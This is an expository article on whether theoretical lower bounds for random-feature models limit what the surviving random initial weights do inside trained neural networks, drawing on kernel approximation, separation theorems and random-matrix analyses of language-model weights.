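# Do lower bounds for random features limit what leftover random weights do in trained networks?

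## Random features, trained networks and the random part of trained weights

A random-feature model combines functions that are drawn at random before the task is known, and training adjusts only the weight given to each function. These models are closely related to neural networks, but mathematicians have proved that there are functions that ordinary networks learn easily and random-feature models of practical size cannot. Ordinary networks also start from random weights, however, and training often leaves part of that randomness in place. Whether the proofs limit what this remaining random part does depends on the network.

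### Layers, width and readouts

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, the vector x, and produces another list, with one number from each neuron in the layer. Neuron i multiplies each entry of x by a separate weight, sums the products, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function s (the activation). Its output is s(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where the vector wᵢ holds the neuron's weights and wᵢ·x is the sum of the products. A common activation is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it, and the layer's weight matrix W has the vectors wᵢ as its rows.

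A linear readout is a weighted sum of features in which training adjusts only the weights of the sum. The features are whatever functions feed that sum. A network with one hidden layer of width r and a linear readout computes

f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ s(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to r.

In an ordinary network, training adjusts both the readout weights uᵢ and the wᵢ and bᵢ inside the neurons. In a random-feature model, the wᵢ and bᵢ keep their random initial values, and training adjusts only the uᵢ. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, define the model as a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its initialization. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, use a much broader definition. Their features can be almost any functions drawn from a fixed distribution, even whole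 deep networks with random weights, as long as they are chosen independently of the target function.

Fixing the features makes training easy because the output is then linear in the uᵢ. The squared error forms a single bowl, and a computer can find its lowest point directly. Once the wᵢ move too, finding the lowest point is no longer guaranteed, but a neuron can turn towards the direction in the data that matters. This is a large gain in high dimensions. A direction drawn at random in 1,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any direction named in advance, so the two are nearly perpendicular. A trained network can rotate one neuron to the right direction, while a random-feature model has to combine many neurons that point elsewhere to produce the same response.

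### From kernel methods to wide networks

Yehudai and Shamir trace the idea of random features to the random connections in Rosenblatt's Perceptron machine of the 1950s. Its modern use began as a way to save computing time. A kernel method, such as the support vector machine, makes predictions by comparing inputs through a similarity function k(x, y), the kernel. Kernel methods can fit very complicated functions, but the table of similarities between training examples grows with the square of their number, so half a million examples give 250 billion entries. In 2007 Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proposed a way to avoid computing this table. For a suitable kernel, they draw a direction ω from a probability distribution that the kernel determines (its Fourier transform), draw a random shift b, and compute √2 cos(ω·x + b). This is the neuron formula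 above with a cosine as the activation. The product of the feature's values at two inputs x and y equals k(x, y) on average, and averaging the product over many such features gives a close estimate. They then train an ordinary linear method on these features.

Random features saved a lot of time, but their accuracy depended on which random functions Rahimi and Recht drew. On a forest-cover dataset with 522,000 examples, an exact support vector machine took 44 hours and misclassified 2.2% of the test points. Linear regression on 5,000 random cosine features took 71 minutes and misclassified 11.6%. Rahimi and Recht also tried features that cut the input space into randomly shifted grids. With these, the same regression took 25 minutes and misclassified 2.2%, matching the exact method. Random features vary in ability because the distribution they are drawn from already carries assumptions about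 the task.

A year later, the same pair published *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, which drops the link to kernels. Its method draws any bounded nonlinear functions at random, then fits the output weights. The paper guarantees that with K features and m training examples, the expected loss exceeds that of the best function in a certain class by an amount that shrinks like 1/√K + 1/√m. The class consists of mixtures of the features in which no feature's weight is out of proportion to its chance of being drawn. Lower bounds for fixed sets of functions already existed, and the paper explains that the guarantee does not contradict them because the random features have to come close to one target function with high probability, not to every function in the class at once. In experiments against Adaboost, which selects features one by one to suit the data, the random version needed many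 more features to reach the same error but took between a tenth and a thousandth of the time. According to the survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020), later applications include the attention mechanism of Transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

Theorists reached random features by a different route, through a series of papers in the late 2010s. These papers proved that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the error, succeeds on very wide networks. The proofs rely on the fact that the inner weights of such a network hardly move. The output is a sum over many neurons, so small helpful shifts in each neuron add up to a large change in the output, and the network can fit its data while every neuron stays close to where it began. With a suitable step size and a limited number of steps, replacing the trained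 first layer with the initial one and keeping the trained readout gives a random-feature model whose output differs from the trained network's by at most a small ε.

Other papers in the same group freeze the readout and train the inner weights, and Yehudai and Shamir show that this also reduces to learning with random features. A ReLU neuron is the linear function w·x multiplied by an on/off switch set by the sign of w·x. If training flips few switches, the initial random weights still decide which neurons are on for a given input, so the network is a linear model over the features those switches define.

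Misiakiewicz and Montanari call training "lazy" when it keeps a network close to its linear approximation around the starting weights. They stress that laziness comes from how the network is scaled, not from width itself. With other ways of taking the width to infinity, the features change during training, and the resulting networks can do better.

If these proofs cover only what random features can learn, then every limit on random features also limits the proofs. Yehudai and Shamir proved that for a random-feature model to approximate even a single ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs, either the number of features or the size of the readout weights must grow exponentially with the input dimension, although gradient descent learns such a neuron easily. A separation theorem like this one shows that trained networks efficiently learn some functions for which a random-feature model needs far more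 features or far larger readout weights. Yehudai and Shamir were addressing a theory of why neural networks succeed, not the random weights left over inside a network whose features have moved.

### What training leaves in place

Any trained weight matrix splits exactly into two terms,

W = W₀ + D,

where W₀ holds the initial random weights and D, the learned update, is the trained weights minus the initial ones. The random residue is the part of the trained weights that the network inherits from its random initialization. Nothing in plain gradient descent removes W₀, because each step only adds something to the matrix already there. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, does wear it down. At a shrinkage of one part in ten thousand per step, about 37% of the initial contribution is left after 10,000 steps. In the split above that shrinkage counts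 as part of D, so with weight decay the residue is a scaled-down copy of W₀.

D often has a much simpler structure than W₀. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) writes trained weights as an initial Gaussian matrix plus an update of finite rank, meaning that D responds to a limited number of input directions, at most one for each training step in that analysis. In an invented example, W₀ is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of random entries with a typical size of 0.032, which stretches no input by more than a factor of about 2. D responds to only one direction and stretches it by a factor of 4, with its effect spread evenly over all the entries. Each entry then changes by about 0.004, an eighth of its typical size. D has a larger effect than W₀ on inputs along that direction but no effect on inputs at right angles to it, for which the layer's response comes from W₀ alone. Knowing that the weights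 are mostly random, or that the learned part is strong, therefore doesn't settle which term the network relies on.

*Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) reports the size of D relative to W₀ in the three convolutional layers of a small image network after 40 passes through the training data. The ratios were 29.4%, 90.4% and 119.2% under backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. From the same starting weights, they were 2.1%, 7.2% and 0.0% under predictive coding, an alternative learning rule. These figures come from a single run and can't be assumed to hold for large models. In a network of any size, though, a displacement of 29.4% can turn a layer's weights, taken as one long vector, by at most about 17 degrees, so the first layer here stayed close to its random start under backpropagation. With a displacement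 of 119.2%, training may have added a large update to an intact W₀, or it may have erased W₀ and replaced it with new weights, and the ratio alone does not distinguish the two.

### Two tempting inferences

Someone who knows a separation theorem and then finds random-looking weights in a trained network is likely to jump to one of two conclusions.

Separation theorems prove that random features are weak, but they do not establish that the random part of trained weights computes nothing of interest. If that were true, someone trying to understand the network could subtract or ignore the initial weights W₀ and study only the update D. Researchers do set W₀ aside, though not always because of the theorems. *AI Engram* (2026), a method for locating memories in weights, defines the update as final minus initial weights, then replaces the initial weights with zero on the assumption that a random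 start contributes negligible structure to what the network learns. This assumption may be reasonable, but in practice the replacement leaves the random part in the matrix under study.

The theorem concerns a complete model, in which random features act on the raw input and a linear readout produces the output. In a deep network, the residue is one component among many. Earlier trained layers may prepare its inputs, later ones may process its outputs, and D acts inside the same neurons. A component can be indispensable even if it would fail as a complete model. For example, a linear readout on top of a layer that only copies its input cannot reproduce a ReLU neuron that switches on in the middle of the data, yet replacing that layer's output with zeros would stop everything after it from working. Weak features can also be useful, and Yehudai and Shamir also use random features to prove that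 wide networks can learn polynomials of low degree. Dismissing the residue is better justified where the network closely resembles the theorem's model, with random neurons directly on the input, inputs of the kind the proof assumes, only a weighted sum afterwards, and a target that the proof covers.

The theorems can still apply to trained networks. A random-feature model is itself trained, in its readout. In a lazily trained wide network, every weight may be updated while the network stays so close to a random-feature model that the lower bound applies almost unchanged. Training also changes some layers more than others. In the image network above, one layer moved four times as far as another in the same run. But training can break a premise of the proofs, which require features chosen independently of the target. Neurons that have turned towards the task no longer meet that requirement.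 W₀ by itself still does, because it was drawn before training began, so the theorems still constrain any part of the computation that consists only of W₀ and a linear readout.

Which conclusion is closer to the truth for a given network therefore depends on six things that a reader can check separately. The first is whether the network's performance depends on the random part at all. The next three are whether that part receives the raw input or the output of trained layers, whether it is followed by a plain weighted sum or by more trained neurons, and how much of each neuron's response comes from D. The fifth is whether the layer is narrower than the width the bound requires, with actual numbers put in. The last is whether the inputs vary equally in every direction, as the Gaussian vectors in the proofs do, or mainly along a few.

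## What the lower bounds prove and what they assume

### A linear target

Random features are already expensive when every function involved is linear, and Yehudai and Shamir begin their negative results with that case. The inputs x are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, so each entry is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is w\*·x, where w\* is some vector of length 1. The random features are w₁·x, …, wᵣ·x, with each wᵢ drawn independently from a distribution that favours no direction. Proposition 4.1 covers the case where the number of features r is at most d/2. With probability at least 1 − exp(−cd), for a fixed positive constant c, every choice of readout weights uᵢ then gives

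mean of (Σᵢ uᵢ wᵢ·x − w\*·x)² ≥ 1/4.

For comparison, a model that outputs zero for every input has an error of 1.

The proof is geometric. Any weighted sum of the wᵢ lies in the r-dimensional subspace they span. For Gaussian inputs, the mean squared error equals the squared distance from w\* to that sum. The best readout therefore picks the point in the subspace nearest to w\*, and the error is the squared length of the part of w\* perpendicular to the subspace. Because the wᵢ are drawn independently of w\*, the subspace captures a share r/d of its squared length on average, and so misses at least half when r ≤ d/2. In high dimensions the missed share rarely falls far below its average, and the figure of 1/4 allows for this variation. With d features, the subspace almost surely fills the whole space, so the error is zero. A random-feature model thus needs on the order of d features for a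 function that one trained feature computes, however large its readout weights.

### The theorem for one ReLU neuron

In Theorem 4.1 the target is a ReLU neuron, max(0, w\*·x + b\*), and the cost becomes exponential. The features have the form fᵢ(Wx). Here W is a random matrix with k rows, each a uniformly random vector of length 1, and fᵢ is a function that turns the k numbers in Wx into one. A layer of random ReLU neurons fits this form, and so does a deep random network whose first layer multiplies by W. The order of the choices is part of the theorem:

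1. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the same for every problem. Take any dimension d above c₁, any k, and any family of functions f for which the root mean square of f(Wx) over the inputs never exceeds exp(c₂d), whatever W turns out to be.
2. There is then a bias b\*, no larger in size than 6d⁴ + 1, for which the rest holds.
3. Take any w\* of length d³ and any f₁, …, fᵣ in the family.
4. Now draw W. With probability above 1 − exp(−c₃d), every readout whose mean squared error is at most 1/50 has r·max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(c₃d)/(200d⁴).

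The paper's introduction gives the length of w\* as d², and the proof establishes only the weaker probability 1 − r·exp(−c₃d). Neither discrepancy changes the exponential growth. The theorem bounds only the product of the number of features and the largest readout weight, so it does not rule out a model with few features and enormous readout weights.

Step 3 has to come before step 4. If k is at least d and f could be chosen after seeing W, the theorem would be false. Wx almost surely determines x, so f could recover x and apply the target neuron to it, and this one feature with a readout weight of 1 would reproduce the target exactly. Training a layer after W amounts to choosing f after seeing W. The theorem does hold for any f₁, …, fᵣ chosen without seeing W, including functions chosen to suit w\*, because W scrambles the directions that such functions would need to pick out.

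### Why fixed features miss the target

In their proof, Yehudai and Shamir replace the neuron with a triangle wave ψ, which oscillates between −1 and 1 with period 4 over an interval that reaches about 6d² on either side of zero. They apply ψ to w·x, where w has norm d, so the function forms stripes perpendicular to w. Since w·x is typically about d in size, the inputs spread over many stripes, and the mean square of ψ(w·x) is at least 1/6.

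Stripes in different random directions are almost uncorrelated, and a high-dimensional space can contain exponentially many such patterns. A fixed function can correlate strongly with only a few of them, just as a fixed vector cannot lie close to many perpendicular axes. In the paper's version, f is fixed, w is a uniformly random vector of length d, and the squared correlation between f(x) and ψ(w·x) averages at most 20·exp(−cd) times the mean square of f.

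A weighted sum of r features then has a correlation with the stripes of at most r·max|uᵢ|·exp(−c₃d). Expanding the square gives

mean squared error ≥ 1/6 − 2·r·max|uᵢ|·exp(−c₃d).

The error stays near 1/6 unless r·max|uᵢ| is exponentially large. This condition includes the readout weights because many tiny correlations can add up to a large one if the weights are big enough.

Yehudai and Shamir write ψ as a constant plus a weighted sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons that all point along w and differ only in their biases. If random-feature models could approximate every one of these neurons accurately, their weighted sum would reproduce the stripes, which the previous step rules out. So at least one of the biases must give a hard neuron, though the argument does not show which. The distributions of the inputs and the rows of W do not change under rotation, so a hard neuron stays hard when it is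 rotated. Scaling the neuron up so that its weight vector has length d³ instead of d allows the theorem to use a constant error threshold. For shorter vectors w\*, the same argument rules out only approximations with smaller errors.

### How special the hard targets are

Theorem 4.1 therefore covers every direction of w\*, but only with a special length and bias. The length makes the target very large compared with the error threshold. With a bias of zero, a neuron of length d³ has a mean squared output of d⁶/2, so an error of 1/50 is only 1/(25d⁶) of it. A random-feature model that reproduced 99% of this neuron's mean square would still have an error far above the threshold, so the theorem rules out a nearly perfect copy but not a good approximation.

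Theorem 4.2 covers any distribution over lists of functions f₁, …, fᵣ, with the same limit of exp(c₂d) on their size, and does not require the features to begin with a random matrix. For any such distribution, there exist a w\* of length d³ and a bias b\*, again at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size, such that the bound on r·max|uᵢ| holds at error 1/50 with probability at least 1 − r·exp(−c₃d). But the hard direction now depends on the distribution. Someone who knows a particular neuron in advance can match it by including it among the features, and the theorem remains true because some other neuron is hard for the enlarged list. Theorem 4.2 therefore cannot establish that a particular function, such as the one a given network has learned, is hard for a given set of features.

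An older result is also worst-case. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered functions of d variables whose average frequency, weighted by the strength of each frequency, stays below a constant. A network with n adjustable neurons can approximate every function in this class with a squared error of order 1/n. With n fixed functions and a linear readout, the worst squared error over the class is at least of order n^(−2/d), even for the best choice of the n functions. In 20 dimensions, halving the first bound takes twice as many neurons, while halving the second takes 1,024 times as many functions.

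Barron's proof uses a counting argument that recurs throughout this literature. Take 2n mutually uncorrelated functions, each with a mean square of 1. The linear combinations of n fixed features form a subspace of dimension at most n, and the fractions of mean square that it captures from the 2n functions add up to at most n. The average fraction is therefore at most 1/2, so the subspace misses at least half of the mean square of at least one function. Which function is missed can depend on the features, so, as Yehudai and Shamir point out, this differs from showing that one target chosen in advance cannot be approximated well.

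How often a target is hard depends largely on how fast it varies. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, measured this with the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the function can change per unit of distance. Their inputs are uniform on the cube from −1 to 1 in each of d dimensions, and ε is the permitted root-mean-square error. They found that the number of random ReLU neurons needed for the hardest such function is

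exp(Θ(min((L²/ε²)·log(dε²/L² + 2), d·log(L²/(ε²d) + 2)))),

where Θ means that upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. For a fixed ratio L/ε, this grows only polynomially with the dimension, so random features handle slowly varying functions at moderate accuracy even in high dimensions. The cost becomes exponential in d when the target varies quickly or the permitted error is small.

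The upper bound holds for some distribution of random neurons that depends on L, ε and d but not on the target. To prove it, Hsu and colleagues write a smooth function as a sum of low-frequency waves and each wave as an average over random ReLUs. For the lower bound, they apply the counting argument to sine waves. If a family contains N mutually uncorrelated functions, then for at least one of them, r random features leave an expected share of at least 1 − r/N unexplained. When N is much larger than r, most of the family is hard to approximate with r features.

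They also give an explicit hard function: a multiple of sin(π(x₁ + … + x_ℓ)), where the number of inputs ℓ grows with (L/ε)² until it reaches about half the dimension. It requires at least a quarter as many random neurons as there are ways to choose ℓ inputs out of d. In 40 dimensions, their formula gives a minimum of 10 neurons for L/ε = 20 and about 34 billion for L/ε = 80. The neuron in Theorem 4.1 has a slope of d³, so it is also a very fast-varying target, although its inputs are Gaussian.

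### Six conditions to check

Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that their limit on the readout weights was unnecessary, and later work removed it. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) report in *Approximate is Good Enough* that they strengthened the bound and resolved the question. Their general theorem places no limit on the weights, and neither does the lower bound of Hsu and colleagues. Applying a bound of this kind to a trained network still requires six other conditions.

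1. The features must be independent of the target. Randomness alone is not the weakness. Barron's proof that n adjustable neurons achieve an error of order 1/n also draws neurons at random, but from a distribution fitted to the function in question. A set of weights can look random and still fall outside the lower bounds if the task influenced the distribution it came from.

2. Training must adjust only a linear readout. The counting argument works because r fixed features can produce only an r-dimensional subspace of functions. If training also changes the inside of the features, or adds a nonlinear layer on top, the functions within reach no longer form that subspace, and the count no longer limits them.

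3. The inputs must follow the distribution in the theorem. Theorem 4.1 needs standard Gaussian inputs, which are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. The proof relies on this both to keep the stripes uncorrelated and to rotate the target freely. Hsu and colleagues use uniform inputs on a cube. The theorem of Kamath and colleagues allows any distribution, but someone applying it has to find a large family of functions that are nearly uncorrelated on the inputs at hand.

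4. The target must be fixed from outside. In the theorems, the function to be approximated does not change to suit the features. Inside a network, nobody assigns a function to the random part. The other layers train alongside it and can settle on a division of labour that suits the random weights they happen to have. Theorem 4.2 works in the opposite direction, starting with the features and then selecting a neuron that they cannot match.

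5. The network must be within the stated limits on width and readout weights. Sun, Gilbert and Tewari (2019), in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features*, proved that enough random ReLU features, with directions spread all around the origin, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The lower bounds therefore concern cost. A bound that requires 10 neurons is vacuous for a layer of 1,000: it is true but excludes nothing. Even infinite width doesn't help when data are scarce. Kamath and colleagues show that their minimum number of features is also a minimum number of training examples for kernel methods, because a trained kernel predictor is a weighted sum of one function per example.

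6. The error in the theorem must be the error that matters. All the bounds above use squared error, and they should be compared with the size of the target. In the scaling of Kamath and colleagues, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1/2, and their bound becomes vacuous there. Classification is harder to bound. They note that a strong lower bound on the share of wrongly classified inputs, proved by the same technique, would settle a long-standing question in circuit complexity. Bounds on exact representation can also be misleading. For one class of functions on n bits, an exact representation needs at least 2^Ω(n^(1/4)) features, where Ω hides a constant factor, while on the order of n⁴/ε random features are enough to bring the expected share of mistakes down to ε.

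The conditions do hold for parity functions. A parity function multiplies together a chosen subset of n inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. There are 2ⁿ of these functions, and on uniformly random inputs they are all uncorrelated. Kamath and colleagues prove that a random-feature model needs at least (1 − 2ε)·2ⁿ features to reach an expected loss of ε on every parity. With 20 inputs and a loss of 1/4, which means explaining half of the target's mean square, that is about 524,000 features. Larger readout weights cannot reduce the number. A model built for one known parity still needs only one feature, the parity itself, so the bound relies heavily on the requirement that the features do not depend on the target.

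### Approximation error is not contribution

Suppose that a network meets all six conditions and that the bound is far from vacuous. The bound still doesn't show that the random features contribute little. Let g be the function the network computes, and split it as

g(x) = R(x) + L(x),

where R is the weighted sum of the random features and L is everything else. A separation theorem gives a minimum for the mean square of g − R. But g − R is L. The theorem therefore gives a minimum for how much the rest of the network must supply, and no maximum for R. If someone deletes R, the network outputs L, and the resulting error is the mean square of R. The lower bound places no limit on that either.

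In a linear example with 1,000 dimensions, 500 random linear features and a target w\*·x with w\* of length 1, the best readout of the random features captures about half of the target's mean square. The error is therefore about 1/2, above the 1/4 in Proposition 4.1. Adding a trained feature that supplies exactly the missing part reduces the error to zero. Deleting either the random features or the trained feature then raises it back to about 1/2. Proposition 4.1 holds throughout, even though the random features account for about half of the target's mean square.

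The damage can even exceed the size of the target. Let z be a vector of length 1 perpendicular to w\*, and suppose that the random part produces 10z·x. Used alone, this is useless for the target, with an error of 101 compared with 1 for a model that outputs zero. If the learned part computes w\*·x − 10z·x, the sum is still exactly right, but deleting the random part gives an error of 100. Something like this can happen when training adjusts some weights while others stay fixed, because the learned weights have to cancel any part of the fixed weights' output that doesn't help with the task. Deletion can therefore do large damage despite a large lower bound, and that damage doesn't prove that the random part was computing something useful.

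Some lower bounds do show that random features by themselves can explain almost none of a target, because the minimum error is close to the target's mean square. With 1,000 random features and a family of a million uncorrelated functions, the counting argument shows that the features can capture at most 0.1% of a function's mean square, on average across the family. This is a strong limit if the random part must produce one of those functions alone through a linear readout. Applying it to a trained network's leftover random weights would require identifying a function that those weights must supply alone and showing that the network needs it at the accuracy stated in the bound.

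## Finding the random part of trained weights and testing whether it is used

To apply a lower bound to a network's leftover random weights, we first have to find them, and "the random part" of a trained matrix W can mean three things. It can mean the random residue, which is the part of the initial weights W₀ that survived training. It can also mean the spectral bulk, which is the part of W whose statistics match those of a purely random matrix. Or it can mean weights that do nothing because no input to the layer uses them.

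Weights that look random do not always come from the initial weights W₀, and weights that do come from W₀ are not always unused. Training usually computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so every step adds some noise, and the accumulated noise looks random although none of it comes from W₀. Gradients also pass backwards through later layers, whose weights start out random, so one layer's update can carry the randomness of another. The weights of a lazily trained network consist almost entirely of W₀, yet every input passes through them. Fully learned weights can also go unused. For example, the weights that a language model learned for French may have little effect on English text.

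### How much of W₀ survives

Someone who has the initial checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before training, can measure the residue by projecting W onto W₀. The coefficient is

c = Σ Wᵢⱼ(W₀)ᵢⱼ / Σ (W₀)ᵢⱼ²,

where both sums run over all entries. The matrix cW₀ is then the closest multiple of W₀ to W. The measurement is very sensitive. For two unrelated random matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 entries and equal size, c is typically about 0.001, so a residue of 5% stands out clearly.

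But c is an average over all input directions. If training erased W₀ along 10 of 1,000 directions and left the rest unchanged, c would still be about 0.99, even if the layer's inputs varied only along those 10. Comparing Wx with W₀x for real inputs x avoids this problem, though the chance level is higher, at about 0.03 per input.

Weight decay gives a prediction for c. In its common form, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength, and then subtracts ηGₜ, where Gₜ is the step computed from the gradient. After T steps,

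W = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ W₀ − η Σₜ (1 − ηλ)ᵀ⁻¹⁻ᵗ Gₜ, with t running from 0 to T − 1.

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 74% of W₀ remains after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000.

This calculation assumes a constant learning rate. If η falls linearly to zero over the 100,000 steps, the sum of the per-step decay rates halves and about 22% of W₀ remains. The calculation also ignores any multiple of W₀ in the gradient updates, which depend on W₀ because training started from it. A measured c well above the prediction would show that the updates increased W₀'s contribution on balance, and a c well below it would show that they reduced it.

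Many networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so the effect of the residue depends on its size relative to the other weights, and a residue of 5% need not have 5% of its original effect. Along a direction that the inputs never take, the gradient is zero, so W consists entirely of shrunken W₀. Noise from training fades at the same rate as W₀. At these settings, a step's contribution takes about 33,000 steps to fall to 37% of its original size, so after 100,000 steps a random-looking bulk may contain much more noise from recent steps than W₀.

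W₀ can also leave traces in the learned weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) proposes a fingerprint for language models based on output dimensions that a model favours from its random initialization onwards. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on the same data in the same order from different initial weights, using classifiers trained to tell their outputs apart. The influence of the initial weights was strong early in training and declined between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens. The learned update can preserve either kind of trace after weight decay has worn W₀ away, because early updates depend on W₀ and later updates build on them.

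### What a random matrix looks like

Developers often don't release the initial checkpoint, and then only the appearance of W is available. The usual method begins with a singular value decomposition, which describes a matrix as a set of perpendicular input directions, a stretching factor for each (the singular value), and the output direction to which each one leads. Take a matrix with n rows and m columns, n ≥ m, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. When the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between

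σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m),

and the Marchenko-Pastur law gives their distribution within that range. The input directions, called singular vectors, are random too. The entries of each one follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√m. Analysts treat singular values above the range, or vectors with the wrong distribution of entries, as signs of learning.

The value of σ has to be estimated. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) uses a randomized copy of the layer as its baseline, and *Diffract* (2026) also takes its scale from a randomized matrix. Shuffling the entries of W preserves their overall size, including whatever learning added. If learning accounts for half of the entries' sum of squares, the estimate of σ is about 40% too high, and some learned directions fall inside the range attributed to randomness.

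*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) applied these tests to image classifiers. Its main example is a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons that sorts the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. After training, most of the singular values in the second hidden layer still fitted a slightly modified Marchenko-Pastur curve, with a few larger ones outside it. Only the singular vectors belonging to the largest values had entries that departed clearly from the bell curve.

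Thamm and colleagues also examined the gaps between neighbouring singular values, which follow a universal pattern in random matrices. Across 22 layers in eight networks, including the large image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19, no layer deviated significantly from the pattern. This doesn't show that the randomness came from W₀, because when they subtracted W₀ from the weights of a lazily trained network, the update D passed the same test.

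To compare styles of training, they multiplied the network's output by a factor α and scaled the loss down to match. When α is large, tiny weight changes alter the output substantially, which encourages lazy training, while a small α means the weights must move further.

| Training | α | Test accuracy | Spectrum of the second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 5 | 50.4% | Almost identical to initialization |
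| Typical | 1 | 55.2% | Random bulk with some large outliers |
| Rich | 0.5 | 52.7% | Random bulk with more large outliers |

The lazy network looked untrained in Thamm and colleagues' tests of W, although its accuracy was 50.4% on a task where guessing achieves 10%. When they restored the initial weights of its second hidden layer, accuracy fell to 42.3%, so about eight percentage points depended on an update that the tests had not detected.

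Random matrix theory explains how an update can matter without producing an outlier among the singular values. Suppose a large square random matrix has singular values from 0 to 2, and we add an update of strength θ that responds to a single direction, chosen independently of the matrix. If θ is above 1, an outlier appears at θ + 1/θ, so an update of strength 4 produces one at 4.25. If θ is below 1, no outlier appears. But the random matrix stretches a typical input by a factor of only about 1, so an update of strength 0.9 can have nearly as much effect as W₀ along its own direction without changing the largest singular value.

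Thamm and colleagues give a more extreme case. A network trained to copy another network with random weights can do so perfectly and end up with weights that match every random-matrix prediction. They argue that the method suits image classification because the rule in that data shows up as a few strong directions, but they leave open how far it extends to other problems.

### Removing the bulk

A follow-up by the same three physicists, *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022), tested whether networks need the random-looking values. They found that 14.3% of the singular vectors in one layer deviated from the random prediction. They then set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest. In a convolutional layer trained on correct labels, accuracy on the training images stayed roughly the same until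 they had zeroed about 90% of the values.

Small singular values contribute little to the output whether or not they are random, so it matters how many are removed. In a square random matrix, the smallest half of the singular values accounts for about 11% of the mean squared output on isotropic inputs, while the smallest 90% accounts for about 69%. If a network still performs well without the smallest 90%, that is much stronger evidence that it hardly uses its bulk than if it performs well without the smallest half.

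By contrast, when the same layer was trained on randomly shuffled labels, training accuracy dropped sharply once more than 30% of the singular values were removed. The network had to memorize arbitrary labels, and it stored them mainly in intermediate singular values, whose vectors looked random but held learned information.

When only some labels were wrong, removing these values erased part of the mislabelling the network had learned. Removing them and also shrinking the large values, to correct for the bulk having pushed them up, raised test accuracy by up to 6%. Filtering did not improve networks that the physicists had deliberately overfitted, and they attribute this to information and noise mixing throughout the spectrum.

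### Spectra of language models

Language models contain both nearly random and clearly structured matrices. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) studied BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. In each Transformer block of these models, query and key matrices determine which words exchange information, a value matrix determines what they pass on, and an attention-output matrix adds the result to each word's representation. Query matrices had large outlying singular values in all three models. Attention-output matrices had singular values close to the Marchenko-Pastur range, and in Pythia their main visible change was shrinkage from regularization.

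A matrix that looks untouched at the end of training may have gained structure earlier and then lost it. The physicists compared the singular vectors with the principal directions of the layer's inputs, meaning the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary most, next most and so on. In one Pythia block, the attention-output matrix had become aligned with some of these directions after 1,000 updates, but it lost the alignment later in training.

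Small singular values can also carry learned structure. In a random matrix four times as long as it is wide, the smallest singular value is about a third of the largest, so values close to zero depart from randomness. Pythia's non-square feedforward matrices contained such values. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values damaged Pythia's predictions more than removing a tenth from the middle. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning on a question-answering task barely changed final accuracy, but removing it after fine-tuning caused a sharp drop. Discarding everything below the upper edge of the random range therefore risks deleting learned structure.

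In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) divided the attention weights of 11 Transformers into outliers and bulk. Removing all the outliers from Mistral-7B lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 62.7% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen bulk values from LLaMA-2-7B lowered its score from 45.8% to 32.9%.

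Their dividing line is low. They estimate the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. Combined with the standard formula for the edge, which multiplies that variance by (1 + √γ)², this rule would classify about 31% of the singular values in a purely random square matrix as outliers. In LLaMA-2-7B's attention matrices, it classified between 34% and 37% as outliers. The collapse of Mistral-7B is therefore weak evidence that what the model learned lies outside the random range, because the removal also took out a large share of ordinary strong directions.

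The results for the bulk are more informative, because the cutoff is so low that values below it should lie well inside the random range. In LLaMA-3-8B, removing 7,013 bulk singular values from the value matrices, about a fifth of their total, lowered the MMLU score from 66.0% to 25.4%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell only from 81.2% to 77.9%. Dewage and colleagues conclude that the bulk is "not purely noise". Their experiment doesn't distinguish learned structure in the bulk from surviving initial weights that other layers rely on.

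### Whether the inputs reach the random part

The alignment between singular vectors and principal input directions is also a poor measure of use. Staats and his co-authors found little alignment inside the random range, but a random vector still has a small component along each principal direction. Low alignment means that the matrix acts on the inputs without favoring particular directions, so it can still affect the output. A direct measure takes a candidate random part R, such as cW₀ or the bulk, and compares the size of Rx with that of Wx on the inputs x that the layer receives.

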